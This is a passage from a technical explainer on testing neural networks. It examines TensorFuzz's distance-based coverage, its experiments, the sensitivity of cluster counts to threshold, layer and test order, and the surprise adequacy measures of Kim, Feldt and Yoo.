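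The tester also chooses which neurons go into the vector. Odena and Goodfellow treat this as an empirical question, and say that the logits or the layer just before them often give good results. Nearly every classifier has both, and they are usually short vectors, which keeps the search fast.

Logits leave out much of what happens inside the network. If the network confidently mistakes the clown for a car, the clown's logits may look just like those of a real red car. The image would then add no coverage, even if its activations in an earlier layer were unlike those of any input the fuzzer had stored. The objective function might still catch the error, but the fuzzer wouldn't keep the image for further mutation.

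Like DeepHunter, TensorFuzz runs its mutants through the network in batches to save time. According to *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), only the network gets the full speedup, because the code that mutates inputs and handles the feedback still processes inputs individually in ordinary Python.

A network may also give different activations when it runs twice on the same input, because of rounding or built-in random operations. TensorFuzz does not try to prevent this. If the second run produces new coverage, the fuzzer stores the input twice. The distance threshold makes such duplicates rarer than exact counting would, since most rounding differences are presumably far smaller than L.

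### Choosing and mutating inputs

TensorFuzz worked acceptably when it chose inputs from the corpus uniformly at random, but Odena and Goodfellow found it faster to favour recent ones. At time t, an input c_k that joined the corpus at time t_k has the probability

```
p(c_k, t) = e^(t_k − t) / (sum of e^(t_j − t) over all inputs j in the corpus)
```

For three inputs that joined at times 1, 2 and 3, the probabilities of being chosen are about 9%, 24% and 67%. An input ten time units older than another is about 22,000 times less likely to be chosen.

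The formula favors recent inputs, on the reasoning that they are more likely to lead to new coverage. This advantage was meant to fade with time, but the factor e^(−t) appears in every term and cancels out, so the probabilities change only when a new input joins the corpus. If the fuzzer stops finding inputs to add, it keeps choosing its newest one just as often. DeepHunter's rule, by contrast, lowers an input's probability each time the fuzzer chooses it.

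Favouring recent inputs produces long chains of mutations. Suppose a fuzzer starts from one seed and keeps every mutant. If it chooses which input to mutate uniformly at random, the 10,000th input will on average be only about ten mutations away from the seed. If it uses the formula, with time advancing by one for each addition, the average will be about 6,300. Noise therefore builds up much faster, which may be one reason the formula worked better.

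Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026), in *FuzzInsight*, describe TensorFuzz's selection differently. They say the fuzzer takes the five newest inputs and one random input from the whole corpus, then picks one of these six with equal probability. This also strongly favours recent inputs, but an old input's small chance of being picked doesn't shrink as fast.

They tested this version on four image-recognition tasks, with other coverage criteria in place of the distance rule. In 15,000 rounds of fuzzing, about 7% of the starting images led to a misclassified mutant, compared with about 65% under DeepHunter's selection rule. That may be enough for a tester who needs one example of a fault, but it gives a very incomplete count of the images that can be made to fail. Xie and colleagues likewise reported in 2019 that selecting diverse inputs mattered more than selecting recent ones for raising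 coverage and detecting defects.

For images, TensorFuzz has two mutators. One adds white noise, which changes each pixel by an independent random amount, with a strength that the tester sets. The other does the same but, like DeepHunter, limits how far any pixel can move from its value in the original seed. If a pixel starts at 0.5 and the limit is 0.1, it stays between 0.4 and 0.6 however many mutations follow. Both mutators keep pixels within the range of the training data.

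For text, the mutator deletes, adds or replaces one character at a random position, with equal probability for each operation. It uses only characters that occur in the training data.

### Numerical errors

In the first of three experiments in the 2018 paper, Odena and Goodfellow looked for inputs that make a network produce NaN ("not a number"), the value a computer returns for undefined calculations such as zero divided by zero. They trained a digit classifier on MNIST to 98% accuracy, using a deliberately poorly written loss function (the function that measures how wrong the network's answers are during training).

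The paper does not describe the bad code, but one common mistake can cause such an error. To turn logits into probabilities, a program raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. A 32-bit floating-point number cannot exceed about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which is roughly e^88.7. If a logit reaches 89, its exponential overflows to infinity, and dividing that by the total, which is also infinity, gives NaN. Subtracting the largest logit from all of them first avoids the overflow and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

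No image in MNIST triggered an error. TensorFuzz started from randomly chosen MNIST images and found an error in all ten runs. Random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples each. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the million random samples were independent, this suggests that fewer than about three in a million would trigger the error.

The distance rule may suit this task especially well. If the fuzzer tracks logits, it soon stores vectors throughout the region where ordinary images fall. After that, mostly unusual logits count as new, including the very large ones that expose the common mistake above. Searching for novelty would not help in this way to find a fault that occurs at ordinary-looking logits.

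Odena and Goodfellow also considered whether gradients, which DeepXplore used to decide how to change each pixel, could find these errors faster. But they saw no obvious quantity for a gradient-based search to increase, because there is no simple way to measure how close an ordinary number is to NaN.

Later work avoided this problem by examining the operation before it fails. Sharmin, Zahid and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Detecting Numerical Instability in Machine Learning Applications via Soft Assertions*, collected 61 functions that can produce numerical errors. For each one, they trained a small model to predict whether the function's input should increase or decrease to trigger an error. During fuzzing, gradients are used to work out how to change the program's input so that the function's input moves in the predicted direction. For the overflow above, the model would predict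 that the logit should increase.

Their fuzzer found all 79 known bugs in a standard collection of programs and 13 new ones in 15 real applications, where five other fuzzers found hardly any. Some of these bugs never produce NaN. In one program, a function for comparing vectors returned 0.84 instead of 0.91 because the library replaced a very small number with a slightly larger one. Gradient search thus works for numerical errors if the tester knows which operations are risky. TensorFuzz doesn't need that knowledge, but it has no gradient to guide how it changes inputs.

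### Disagreements between two versions of a model

The second experiment concerned quantization, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits so that the network runs faster or fits on a phone. Odena and Goodfellow trained another MNIST classifier with 32-bit numbers, this time without the deliberate mistake, then reduced all its weights and activations to 16 bits. The two versions gave the same answer on all 10,000 test images.

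They then fuzzed individual test images, allowing each pixel to change by at most 0.4, and counted an input as a fault if the two versions disagreed on it. TensorFuzz found a disagreement for about 70% of the images they tried, while random search found none with the same number of mutations. The test set alone would not have revealed that quantization changed any predictions.

Such disagreements usually need a near-tie between two classes. In the common 16-bit format, numbers between 8 and 16 are about 0.008 apart, so logits of 8.003 and 8.001 both round to 8. The 32-bit version picks the first class, while the 16-bit version has to break a tie and may pick the second. Rounding in earlier layers can make the versions disagree even when the gap is larger, but they still agree on an image with a clear winner. Coverage used only the activations of the 32-bit version, so the fuzzer received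 no information about near-ties or the 16-bit version. It had to come across near-ties while looking for unfamiliar activations.

A gradient method could search for near-ties directly by shrinking the gap between the two highest logits. The paper doesn't compare TensorFuzz with such a method, although its objection to using one to find NaNs doesn't apply here. The experiment therefore shows that TensorFuzz can find these disagreements where random search fails, but not whether it is a good way to find them.

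The 70% figure is also less precise than it looks. The paper doesn't report how many images this figure is based on, but the accompanying graph shows ten runs. If those were all the runs, seven successes would be compatible with a true rate between about 35% and 93%.

The limit on pixel changes is also loose. Each pixel can change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to turn black into a medium grey and twice what DeepHunter allows at β = 0.2. Odena and Goodfellow argue that nearly all images within this limit are still clearly recognizable digits. If so, at least one version is wrong whenever the two disagree. But users of a digit reader would rarely submit images with this kind of noise, so the result is weak evidence of how often quantization would cause errors in practice.

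### Banned words from a language model

For the third experiment, Odena and Goodfellow trained a small language model on Shakespeare. The model was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes text one character at a time and updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, after each character. It continues whatever opening text the user supplies. The fuzzer mutated the opening text and looked for continuations that repeated a word too many times or contained one of ten banned words.

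TensorFuzz measured coverage using the model's hidden state after the model had read the opening text. The hidden state is a list of numbers whose length is the same however long the text is, so the distance rule needed no adaptation, which supports the claim that the rule is general. The model chooses each next character partly at random, so the experimenters reset the random number generator to the same starting point for each test. The same opening therefore always produced the same continuation.

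TensorFuzz and random search each ran once for 24 hours. Both produced repeated words, but TensorFuzz produced six of the ten banned words and random search produced one. Giving both the same amount of time is fair, and probably favors random search, because it doesn't have to store and compare vectors. But a single run of each is weak evidence. Changing the opening text also changes which characters the fixed random numbers select, so luck may have decided some of the finds, and a second pair of runs with a different starting point could have come out quite differently.

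### Testing properties

In 2019, Odena and Goodfellow published a new version of the work with Catherine Olsson and David Andersen at the machine learning conference ICML. This version combines coverage-guided fuzzing with property-based testing, in which a tester states a property that a function should always have and a program generates inputs that might violate it. For a list-sorting function, one property is that no item in the result is smaller than the one before it. The tester doesn't have to work out the correct result for any particular list.

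Checking properties suits neural networks because correct answers are often hard to obtain. For example, a fuzzer's objective function can check that the loss is never NaN, or that the 16-bit version of a network gives the same answer as the 32-bit version.

The 2019 version reports that the system exposed broken loss functions in popular projects on GitHub, the code-sharing site. This is stronger evidence of practical value than the first experiment of 2018, because the mistakes were in other people's code and nobody had planted them. The system also helped improve the performance of TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library. The natural test for such work is whether the faster code returns the same results as the code it replaces.

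These are mostly ordinary software bugs. A broken loss function is a programmer's mistake on a particular line, and the network's weights matter mainly because they determine which numbers reach that line. The successes are therefore weaker evidence that TensorFuzz can find faults in what a network has learned, such as mistaking a clown for a car.

Odena and Goodfellow released TensorFuzz as an open-source prototype and hoped people would use it to test real software. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, the original TensorFuzz repository last changed on 25 September 2018, less than three weeks after its creation, and its owners have since archived it.

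### What random search does not rule out

All three experiments in the 2018 paper compare TensorFuzz with random search, but the two may differ in more than the distance rule. TensorFuzz can mutate its own mutants. The paper barely describes its random search, and if that search only mutates the original seeds, it can never go far from them. Independent noise grows with the square root of the number of mutations, so 100 mutations typically move a pixel ten times as far as one does, unless its value hits a limit. A million single mutations might then miss an error that a chain of 100 would find easily.

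One could measure how much of the advantage comes from this drift by running a fuzzer that keeps every mutant, or one that keeps a random selection of about as many as the distance rule keeps. Odena and Goodfellow tried neither, and they did not replace the distance rule with neuron coverage or any other criterion. Their results support the combination of stored mutants, recent inputs and distance threshold, but don't show that the threshold itself is responsible for the advantage.

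This is harder to settle because the 2018 paper doesn't give the threshold L for any of its experiments. When Demir, Eniser and Sen (2019) ran TensorFuzz's public code on small image classifiers in *DeepSmartFuzzer*, they found the original threshold so low that any small mutation could raise coverage, and they had to set it much higher. They tracked the layer before the logits, where distances may be larger, so the same setting may have worked in the original experiments. But if it was too low there as well, TensorFuzz was in effect keeping nearly every mutant, a rule its designers had rejected as useless.

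Demir and colleagues also provide part of the missing comparison between criteria. They ran their own fuzzer, which searches for promising sequences of mutations, on LeNet-1 with several criteria. Adversarial examples made up 17.9% of the inputs it produced under the distance rule, 17.4% under k-multisection coverage, and about 6% under neuron boundary and strong neuron activation coverage. The distance rule therefore did only about as well as k-multisection coverage, which treats each neuron separately. Demir and colleagues did not measure how many adversarial examples the same search would produce if it ignored coverage.

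The models in the 2018 experiments were also small, even for their time. A digit classifier has ten logits, and random noise can change them in most of the ways that matter. A network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories has 1,000 logits, so the space of possible logit vectors is far larger. A fuzzer testing that network could keep finding distant vectors and reporting new coverage for as long as it ran without getting any closer to a fault.

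## How the threshold, the layer and the order of tests change the count

Cluster-based coverage is the count of stored vectors. Simple geometry explains much of its behavior, including why it rarely reaches its maximum, why nobody can turn it into a useful percentage, and why the same tests can score differently in a different order. Only experiments can show how much this matters on real networks, and Yuan and colleagues ran the most extensive ones.

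### How high the count can go

The earlier upper limit on the count, (1 + 2R/L)^d for d neurons whose activation vectors lie in a ball of radius R, comes from comparing volumes. With an exact search, the balls of radius L/2 around the stored vectors don't overlap, and they all fit into one ball of radius R + L/2. A ball's volume in d dimensions is proportional to the d-th power of its radius, so the count is at most the ratio of the larger radius to the smaller one, raised to the power d.

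A similar comparison gives a lower limit on the final count. Suppose the network can produce every vector in the large ball and the fuzzer runs until nothing counts as new. Every vector in the large ball then lies within L of a stored one, so balls of radius L around the stored vectors cover the large ball. This takes at least (R/L)^d stored vectors.

For ten logits and R = 5L, the final count is therefore between 5¹⁰, about 9.8 million, and 11¹⁰, about 2.6 × 10¹⁰. A fuzzer that stored 1,000 vectors every second would need almost three hours to reach the lower figure and 300 days to reach the upper one. With 100 neurons, even the lower figure is about 8 × 10⁶⁹. Saturation is very unlikely at such a threshold, and a coverage percentage would mean little, because 100,000 stored vectors from ten logits could be anywhere from 0.0004% to 1% of the final count.

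The true limit may be far lower, because neurons in a layer tend to rise and fall together. If all ten logits were linear functions of three underlying quantities, the upper limit would drop to 11³, or 1,331, and the count might reach that limit during an ordinary run.

### The same tests in a different order

The order of tests can change the count even with a single neuron. For example, three inputs might produce activations of 0, 0.6 and 1.2, with the distance threshold L set to 1. In that order, the fuzzer stores 0, drops 0.6 because it is too close to 0, and stores 1.2, so the count is 2. If 0.6 comes first, the fuzzer drops the other two because each is only 0.6 away from it, and the count stays at 1.

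The count never falls during a run, because the fuzzer never deletes a stored vector, but a larger suite can score lower than a smaller one. The suite {0, 1.2} scores 2 in either order, and adding 0.6 at the front cuts its score to 1. The count therefore has neither the order independence nor the monotonicity that Kim and colleagues ask of a coverage measure. They write that discrete rules such as thresholds ensure monotonicity by design, which is true of neuron coverage because it counts the items on a fixed list that the tests have covered. Under the distance rule, every stored vector becomes the centre of a new region, so the regions depend on which tests came first.

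In the worst case, an early test can lower the count more when the layer is larger. Suppose that, in a layer with d neurons, one activation vector lies at a central point and two more lie along each axis, at a distance of L on either side. The outer vectors are all at least 1.41L apart, so a suite that contains only them scores 2d. If the central vector comes first, none of the outer vectors counts as new and the score is 1. With ten logits, one extra test could reduce the count from 20 to 1, though real tests are unlikely to fall into this pattern.

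Test order can change the count only within limits. Suppose a suite's count is 40 when the tester doubles the threshold to 2L. If the tester then counts again at L, each of those 40 vectors lies within L of some stored vector. The 40 are more than 2L apart, so no two can lie within L of the same stored vector. The count at L is therefore at least 40 in any order, even if the tester adds more tests. By the same argument, the count at L never exceeds the count at L/2. The counts at 2L and L/2 bound the effect of order, although the bounds may be far apart. For the three activations above, they are 1 and 3.

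It is less clear how much order matters in practice. Yuan and colleagues ran each of their counts five times, and the results differed by only about one cluster. But they say they repeated the counts to reduce randomness, and they may have used the same test order each time.

### Bracketing the threshold

If L is too small, inputs that differ only by noise count as new. A tester can estimate the lower limit for L by running the same input several times with changes too faint to matter and measuring how far the activation vector moves.

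The upper limit on L is the farthest that one mutation can move the vector. If L is at least that large, the fuzzer rejects every mutant as too close to its parent, whose vector is already in the store. The corpus then never grows beyond the seeds, and small changes cannot accumulate over several mutations. In the earlier example, one mutation could add at most 1.5 to an activation, so a fuzzer with L = 1.5 would reject every mutant of the seed.

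Demir and colleagues may have encountered both limits. They replaced the original threshold with 30² for LeNet-1, 13² for LeNet-4, 11² for LeNet-5 and 3² for a classifier of small colour photographs. They probably squared the values because the code compares squared distances, in which case L was 30, 13, 11 and 3. The three LeNets classify the same digits with almost the same accuracy, yet L is nearly three times as large for LeNet-1 as for LeNet-5.

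With these settings, TensorFuzz's own fuzzer averaged 0.3 new vectors in two hours on LeNet-1, 1.3 on LeNet-5 and none on the other two networks. Demir and colleagues' fuzzer averaged between 42 and 205. L may have been too large for single mutations, since Demir and colleagues' fuzzer tries several in a row and steps smaller than L can add up. But TensorFuzz also gained little or nothing on the LeNets under neuron boundary coverage, which has no L, so its mutations may simply have been too weak.

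### Scale and the choice of layer

A threshold of 30 is meaningful only for the network it was chosen for, because the scale of a ReLU layer is arbitrary. Multiplying all the layer's incoming weights and biases by 10 makes every activation ten times larger, since ReLU(10z) = 10 · ReLU(z). Dividing the outgoing weights by 10 then gives the next layer the same input as before. The network's outputs don't change, but all distances within the layer are ten times larger.

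In the small car-and-face network, the inputs (3, 2) and (3.1, 2) gave the hidden vectors (4, 0) and (4.2, 0), which are 0.2 apart. With L = 1, the second input doesn't count as new. After the rescaling, the vectors are (40, 0) and (42, 0), which are 2 apart, so the second input counts as new even though the logits for "car" are still 4 and 4.2.

Multiplying L by 10 would cancel this change. But one can also rescale each neuron by a different factor without changing the outputs, and then no single value of L cancels the effect.

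The scale of the logits is not arbitrary in the same way, because rescaling them would change the network's probabilities. But adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, logits of (4, 0) and (104, 100) give the same probabilities but are 141 apart, so the fuzzer would store both under most thresholds.

The choice of layer also determines which differences can count. In a network whose layers form a simple chain, two inputs with the same vector in one layer have the same vector in every later layer, but the reverse need not hold. An early layer therefore separates more inputs, including many that differ only in ways the network later discards, such as the exact shade of a background. A late layer removes many of these differences, and perhaps some that matter. Each layer needs its own threshold L. If a tester uses one threshold for several layers,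 those with the largest activations will probably supply most of the new vectors because of their scale.

### Why distance says less in a large layer

Euclidean distance adds up small differences across all the neurons, so in a large layer they can hide a big change in one of them. Suppose that noise in an image moves every activation by 0.1. A second mutation adds the same noise and a red nose, which moves one of the activations by 3 instead. The distances from the original image are then:

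| Neurons in the layer | Noise alone | Noise and nose | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 3.0 | 9.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | 31.6 | 31.8 | 1.004 |

In the layer of ten neurons, any L between 0.32 and 3.0 separates the nose from the noise. In the largest layer, L would have to lie between 31.6 and 31.8, and if the noise were just 1% stronger, no value of L would work. A real nose would presumably change many neurons, which would make it easier to distinguish from noise.

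Distances between unrelated inputs also become more alike, relative to their average, as the layer grows. Suppose the activations are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The squared distance between two random vectors is then a sum of d independent terms, one per neuron, so its average grows in proportion to d but its spread only in proportion to √d. With ten neurons, a typical distance is 4.4, give or take 1.0. With 1,000 neurons, it is 44.7, still give or take 1.0. In the larger layer, nearly every input would count as new at L = 40 and almost none at L = 50. The effect is weaker in practice because real activations are far from independent, but it is one reason to expect the count to be very sensitive to L.

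### What happened on larger networks

Yuan and colleagues measured cluster-based coverage on real test sets and on sets of near-copies. They made the copies from only 100 of the real inputs, by adding noise to images or shuffling the words of film reviews. One set of copies was as large as the real test set and another was ten times larger. They expected the real inputs to score highest because those inputs are more diverse, though Kim and colleagues dispute this ranking.

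They tested an LSTM on the reviews and three image classifiers (ResNet, VGG and MobileNet, a network designed for phones) on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The thresholds were 10, 20 and 50 for the LSTM and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a threshold of 10 made every input a new cluster for the ResNet, so they used 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000. Each cell below gives the number of clusters added to those from the training data, first for the real inputs, then for the larger set of copies, then for the smaller one:

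| Network and data | Lowest threshold | Middle threshold | Highest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, reviews | 266 / 283 / 265 | 134 / 146 / 137 | 57 / 65 / 1 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 55 / 60 / 44 | 19 / 23 / 19 | 9 / 9 / 7 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 147 / 168 / 137 | 51 / 63 / 48 | 22 / 22 / 21 |
| MobileNet, CIFAR-10 | 37 / 38 / 29 | 9 / 11 / 10 | 7 / 7 / 4 |
| ResNet, ImageNet | 4,945 / 9,787 / 1,333 | 4,918 / 9,771 / 397 | 4,130 / 8,263 / 256 |
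| VGG, ImageNet | 14,532 / 7,681 / 2,148 | 11,914 / 1,606 / 954 | 4,526 / 571 / 426 |
| MobileNet, ImageNet | 4,947 / 43,613 / 4,614 | 4,946 / 12,466 / 2,618 | 4,943 / 531 / 346 |

The real images ranked first in only four of 18 settings, all four on ImageNet, and the real reviews never ranked first. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the older criteria respond more to the number of inputs than to their diversity.

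The distance rule does better when the suites are the same size. The real inputs then score higher than the copies in 18 of the 21 settings, though often by a narrow margin. In tests on BigGAN, a network that generates images, a suite that covered all the image classes also scored higher than one of the same size that covered only some, and this was always the case. But a suite of 16,000 inputs from half the classes always scored higher than one of 3,200 from all of them. The count therefore reflects diversity to some extent, but a tester can also raise it by adding more inputs like those already in the suite.

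The threshold can change which test set scores higher. For MobileNet on ImageNet, the larger set of noisy copies scored nearly nine times as high as the real photographs at a threshold of 1,000, but at 5,000 the real photographs scored more than nine times as high as the copies. On CIFAR-10, a threshold of 50 produced almost no new clusters. For the ResNet, 10,000 real images added nine clusters, and so did 100,000 noisy copies. The count can therefore saturate if the threshold is large enough.

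Yuan and colleagues also measured adversarial examples made from CIFAR-10's training images. At a threshold of 10, these added fewer clusters than the ordinary test images did, for all three classifiers and both attacks. On the ResNet, the test images added 55 clusters and the adversarial examples added 5 or 29, depending on the attack. One would expect this if small changes to a training image leave its vector close to one already in the store. The adversarial examples fooled the classifiers more than 98% of the time, so an input can expose a fault without being far from earlier ones.

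When Yuan and colleagues used the count to guide a fuzzer on the ResNets, the outcome again depended on the threshold L. With a threshold of 10 on CIFAR-10, the fuzzer kept 52 mutants, of which 37 were faults. With a threshold of 1,000 on ImageNet, it kept one mutant in each of its 10,000 rounds, and 7,902 of them were faults. Random mutation, with no check on coverage or on how much the image had changed, produced 6,448 faults in 10,000 mutants.

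Top-k patterns offer a more informative comparison, because they had counted all 50,000 noisy photographs as new on the same network. A fuzzer guided by this criterion accepts almost any mutant that stays within the limits on pixel changes. It found 7,190 faults in 10,000 mutants. The faults were spread over 711 classes, compared with 708 for the distance rule. This test is close to the control missing from the TensorFuzz experiments, and it suggests that most of the gain over random mutation came from something other than the distance threshold.

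### The cost of comparing with everything stored

With an exact search, every stored vector slows later tests. If all inputs count as new, n inputs require n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, or about 50 million for 10,000 inputs and five billion for 100,000. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Antidote or Placebo?*, a study of coverage criteria for language models, that the work for neuron coverage grows only in proportion to the number of tests.

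Yuan and colleagues took 75.9 seconds to compute cluster-based coverage for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images on the ResNet, compared with 2.3 seconds for neuron coverage. An approximate search like TensorFuzz's reduces the time, but the fuzzer still has to store the vectors. At 32 bits per number, 100,000 vectors from a layer of 1,000 neurons occupy 400 megabytes.

### Possible repairs

One could set L from the training data, for example as the typical distance between a training input and its nearest neighbour. L would then scale with the layer's activations, but the count would still depend on the order of the tests. Yuan and colleagues note that users need to find the range of distances for each model first, but neither they nor Demir and colleagues tested an automatic rule like this.

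Normalised distances also correct for differences in scale. Dividing each neuron's activation by its standard deviation on the training data cancels any rescaling, even if every neuron has a different factor. But a neuron that hardly varied in training can then dominate the distance. Cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths, cancels only a rescaling of the whole layer by a single factor.

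*One Fuzzer, Many Reasoners* (2026) uses cosine similarity to group failures after fuzzing. When the similarity required to group two failures rose from 0.95 to 0.99, the number of groups for TensorFuzz rose from 5,910 to 6,590, and the ranking of the seven methods compared stayed the same. The results may be stable largely because the procedure merges only failures that come from the same seed and have the same wrong output. The test does not show whether cosine similarity would guide a fuzzer well.

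A tester could remove the dependence on order by measuring the total volume within distance L of any vector seen so far. For the activations 0, 0.6 and 1.2 with L = 1, this is the length of the interval from −1 to 2.2, which is 3.2 regardless of the order of the tests. Adding a test never shrinks the volume. Kim and colleagues mention volume-based measures as possible future work, but warn that they may be hard to compute.

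A simpler method is to divide the space of activations into a fixed grid before testing and count the cells that contain at least one vector. With cells of width 1, the three activations fill two cells, whatever order they are tested in. The program looks up only one cell per input, however many are already filled. But two nearly identical vectors can fall on opposite sides of a boundary, and this happens more often as the number of neurons grows. If noise moves each activation by 1% of a cell's width and the neurons are independent, the chance of crossing at least one boundary is about 10% with ten neurons and over 99.99% with 1,000.

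The versions of fixed cells that researchers have tested avoid this by using far fewer dimensions. K-multisection coverage divides each neuron's range separately, so it misses combinations that the distance rule can detect. Surprise coverage reduces the whole activation vector to one number, which measures how unusual the vector is compared with the training data, and divides that number's range into buckets.

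## Surprise adequacy: distance from the training data

In *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018; presented at ICSE 2019) proposed surprise adequacy, a score that measures how unusual an input's activation vector is compared with those of the training data. The training data doesn't change during testing, unlike TensorFuzz's corpus, which grows. Kim, Feldt and Yoo expect a network to make more mistakes on inputs unlike those it was trained on.

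The score also lets a tester compare single inputs, which counting criteria do badly. For example, if an input keeps every neuron inside its training range, its k-multisection coverage is always 1/k, because each neuron hits exactly one of its k sections. A tester with 10,000 unlabelled photographs and time to check 500 can't use this coverage to decide which of them to check first.

Kim, Feldt and Yoo want a test suite to range from familiar inputs to very unfamiliar ones, up to a limit that the tester sets. The limit is useful because some unfamiliar inputs are irrelevant. For example, a photograph of a traffic sign would be very different from an animal classifier's training data, but the classifier's answer would hardly matter.

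### Three ways to measure surprise

Likelihood-based surprise depends on how many training vectors lie near the new one. It uses kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on every training vector and averages the heights of all the bumps at the new vector:

```
density(x) = (1/n) · (sum of K(a(x) − a(x_i)) over the n training inputs x_i)
LSA(x)     = −log density(x)
```

Here a(x) is the activation vector of input x, and K is a bell-shaped (Gaussian) function whose width the tester sets, usually by a rule of thumb. Suppose there is one neuron, two training inputs gave it activations of 0 and 1, and K has a standard deviation of 1. A new activation of 0.5 then has a density of 0.35 and a surprise of 1.04. An activation of 4 has a density of 0.0023 and a surprise of 6.08.

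For a classifier, the calculation uses only the training inputs that the network assigns to the same class as x. If the network mistakes the clown for a car, the clown gets a low score only if it resembles the training cars. The method works poorly with many neurons, so Kim, Feldt and Yoo used one layer at a time and dropped neurons whose activations hardly varied.

Distance-based surprise works only for classifiers. It divides one distance by another:

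```
DSA(x) = ‖a(x) − a(x_a)‖ / ‖a(x_a) − a(x_b)‖
```

The double bars stand for Euclidean length. The input x_a is the one whose activation vector is nearest to that of x, among the training inputs that the network assigns to the same class as x. The input x_b is the one whose activation vector is nearest to that of x_a, among the training inputs of all other classes.

Take a layer of two neurons in which two training cars have the vectors (0, 0) and (4, 0) and a training face has (8, 0). The network classifies two new inputs as cars:

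| New input | Nearest car | Distance to it | That car's distance to the face | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 2) | (0, 0) | 2 | 8 | 2/8 = 0.25 |
| (4, 6) | (4, 0) | 6 | 4 | 6/4 = 1.5 |

The second input is more surprising because it lies farther from any known car, and because the car nearest to it is close to a face. Kim, Feldt and Yoo intended the ratio to favour inputs near the boundary between classes, but it only partly does. An input at (6, 0), halfway between a car and the face, scores 2/4 = 0.5, while one at (0, 16), far from both classes, scores 16/8 = 2.

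The third version came from a study at the carmaker Hyundai, Kim, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*. It summarises the training vectors of each class by their mean μ and their covariance matrix S, which records how much each neuron varies and which neurons rise and fall together. The score is the Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

```
MDSA(x) = square root of (a(x) − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (a(x) − μ)
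```

Suppose two neurons' activations on the training data each have a mean of 5 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The vectors (7, 7) and (7, 3) are equally far from the mean in Euclidean distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9. The second is larger because one neuron is high while the other is low, which rarely happened in training.

The mean can be a poor summary of a class's activations. If they form two equal groups, one near 0 and one near 10, with a mean of 5, then an activation of 5 gets a Mahalanobis score of zero even though no training input produced an activation close to it. Likelihood-based surprise would be high there, as long as the kernels in the density estimate are narrow.

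All three versions reduce the problem of scale that affects TensorFuzz's threshold. If every activation in a layer becomes ten times larger, the distance ratio stays the same. The likelihood-based scores all shift by the same amount, provided the density estimate's kernels widen in proportion, so the ranking of inputs doesn't change. The Mahalanobis score stays the same even if each neuron's activations are multiplied by a different factor.

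The versions of surprise adequacy sometimes rank the same inputs differently. *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing* (Kim, Feldt and Yoo, 2023), an extended version of the first paper, compared their rankings. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between likelihood-based and distance-based surprise was only 0.10, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On three other image datasets, it was between 0.75 and 0.86.

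### From scores to coverage

To turn scores into coverage, the tester picks an upper bound U and divides the range from 0 to U into n equal buckets. Surprise coverage is the share of buckets that contain the score of at least one test:

```
SC(X) = (number of buckets containing the score of at least one x in X) / n
```

With U = 2 and four buckets, scores of 0.25 and 1.5 fall into the first and third buckets, so coverage is 50%. An input that scores 2.3 adds no coverage because the criterion excludes inputs that score above U as too surprising.

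The training data and the buckets are fixed before testing starts, so each input always gets the same score and bucket, whatever the fuzzer tried earlier. Unlike cluster-based coverage, surprise coverage therefore doesn't depend on the order of the inputs and never decreases as inputs are added. It also has a known maximum of 100%, although a given bucket may contain no realistic inputs.

Coverage depends heavily on U. If a suite fills every bucket and the tester then doubles U, the suite's coverage drops to 50%. Kim, Feldt and Yoo chose the bounds by hand. For likelihood-based surprise, they used 2,000 for an MNIST classifier, 100 for a CIFAR-10 classifier and 5 for a network that steers a car. The 2023 version adds a lower bound because a density can exceed 1, which makes its negative logarithm negative.

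Reducing a whole activation vector to one score loses a lot of information. In the example above, an input at (4, 1) is 1 away from the car at (4, 0), which is 4 away from the face, so its score is 1/4 = 0.25. The input at (0, 2) also scores 0.25. The two vectors are 4.1 apart, so TensorFuzz with L = 1 would store both, but the second wouldn't increase surprise coverage because it has the same score as the first.

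The number of buckets limits how far the criterion can guide a fuzzer. Each input fills at most one bucket, so a fuzzer that keeps only inputs that fill a new one can keep no more inputs than there are buckets. Kim, Feldt and Yoo used 1,000 buckets, and the 10,000 MNIST test images filled 46% of them under distance-based surprise. A fuzzer that started from those images could add at most 540 inputs, however many kinds of fault the network had.

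If the training portraits lie at (5, 0), the training cars at (0, 5) and a misclassified clown with a red nose at (5, 5), the clown scores 5/7.07, or 0.71, while an ordinary car scores close to 0. Although the clown looks unusual, the fuzzer keeps it only if no earlier input of any kind scored about 0.71.

A search can also use the score directly, without buckets. The 2023 article describes SINVAD, a test generator that searches for images with high surprise among those an image-generating model can produce.

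When Kim, Feldt and Yoo added 5,000 adversarial examples to the MNIST test images, distance-based coverage rose from 46% to 72.3% and likelihood-based coverage from 29.5% to 62%. Neuron coverage rose only from 42.7% to 45.5%. Surprise coverage can evidently increase more than neuron coverage, but as in the DeepGauge experiments, part of the rise may come from the larger number of tests.

### Detecting adversarial examples

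The 2018 experiments used two steering networks and two image classifiers: a five-layer MNIST classifier with 99.3% accuracy and a 12-layer CIFAR-10 classifier with 82.3% accuracy. Both classifiers were less accurate on test images with higher surprise. The 2023 article reported the same pattern on ImageNet. Altered driving photographs with high surprise scores tended to be hard for people to recognise, though some were barely distorted and just had a brownish tinge that was rare in the training data.

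Kim, Feldt and Yoo then tested whether they could use surprise to tell adversarial examples from ordinary images. For each of five attacks, they made 10,000 adversarial examples and fitted a simple statistical classifier to the surprise scores of 1,000 of them and 1,000 ordinary images. They tested the classifier on the remaining 9,000 of each.

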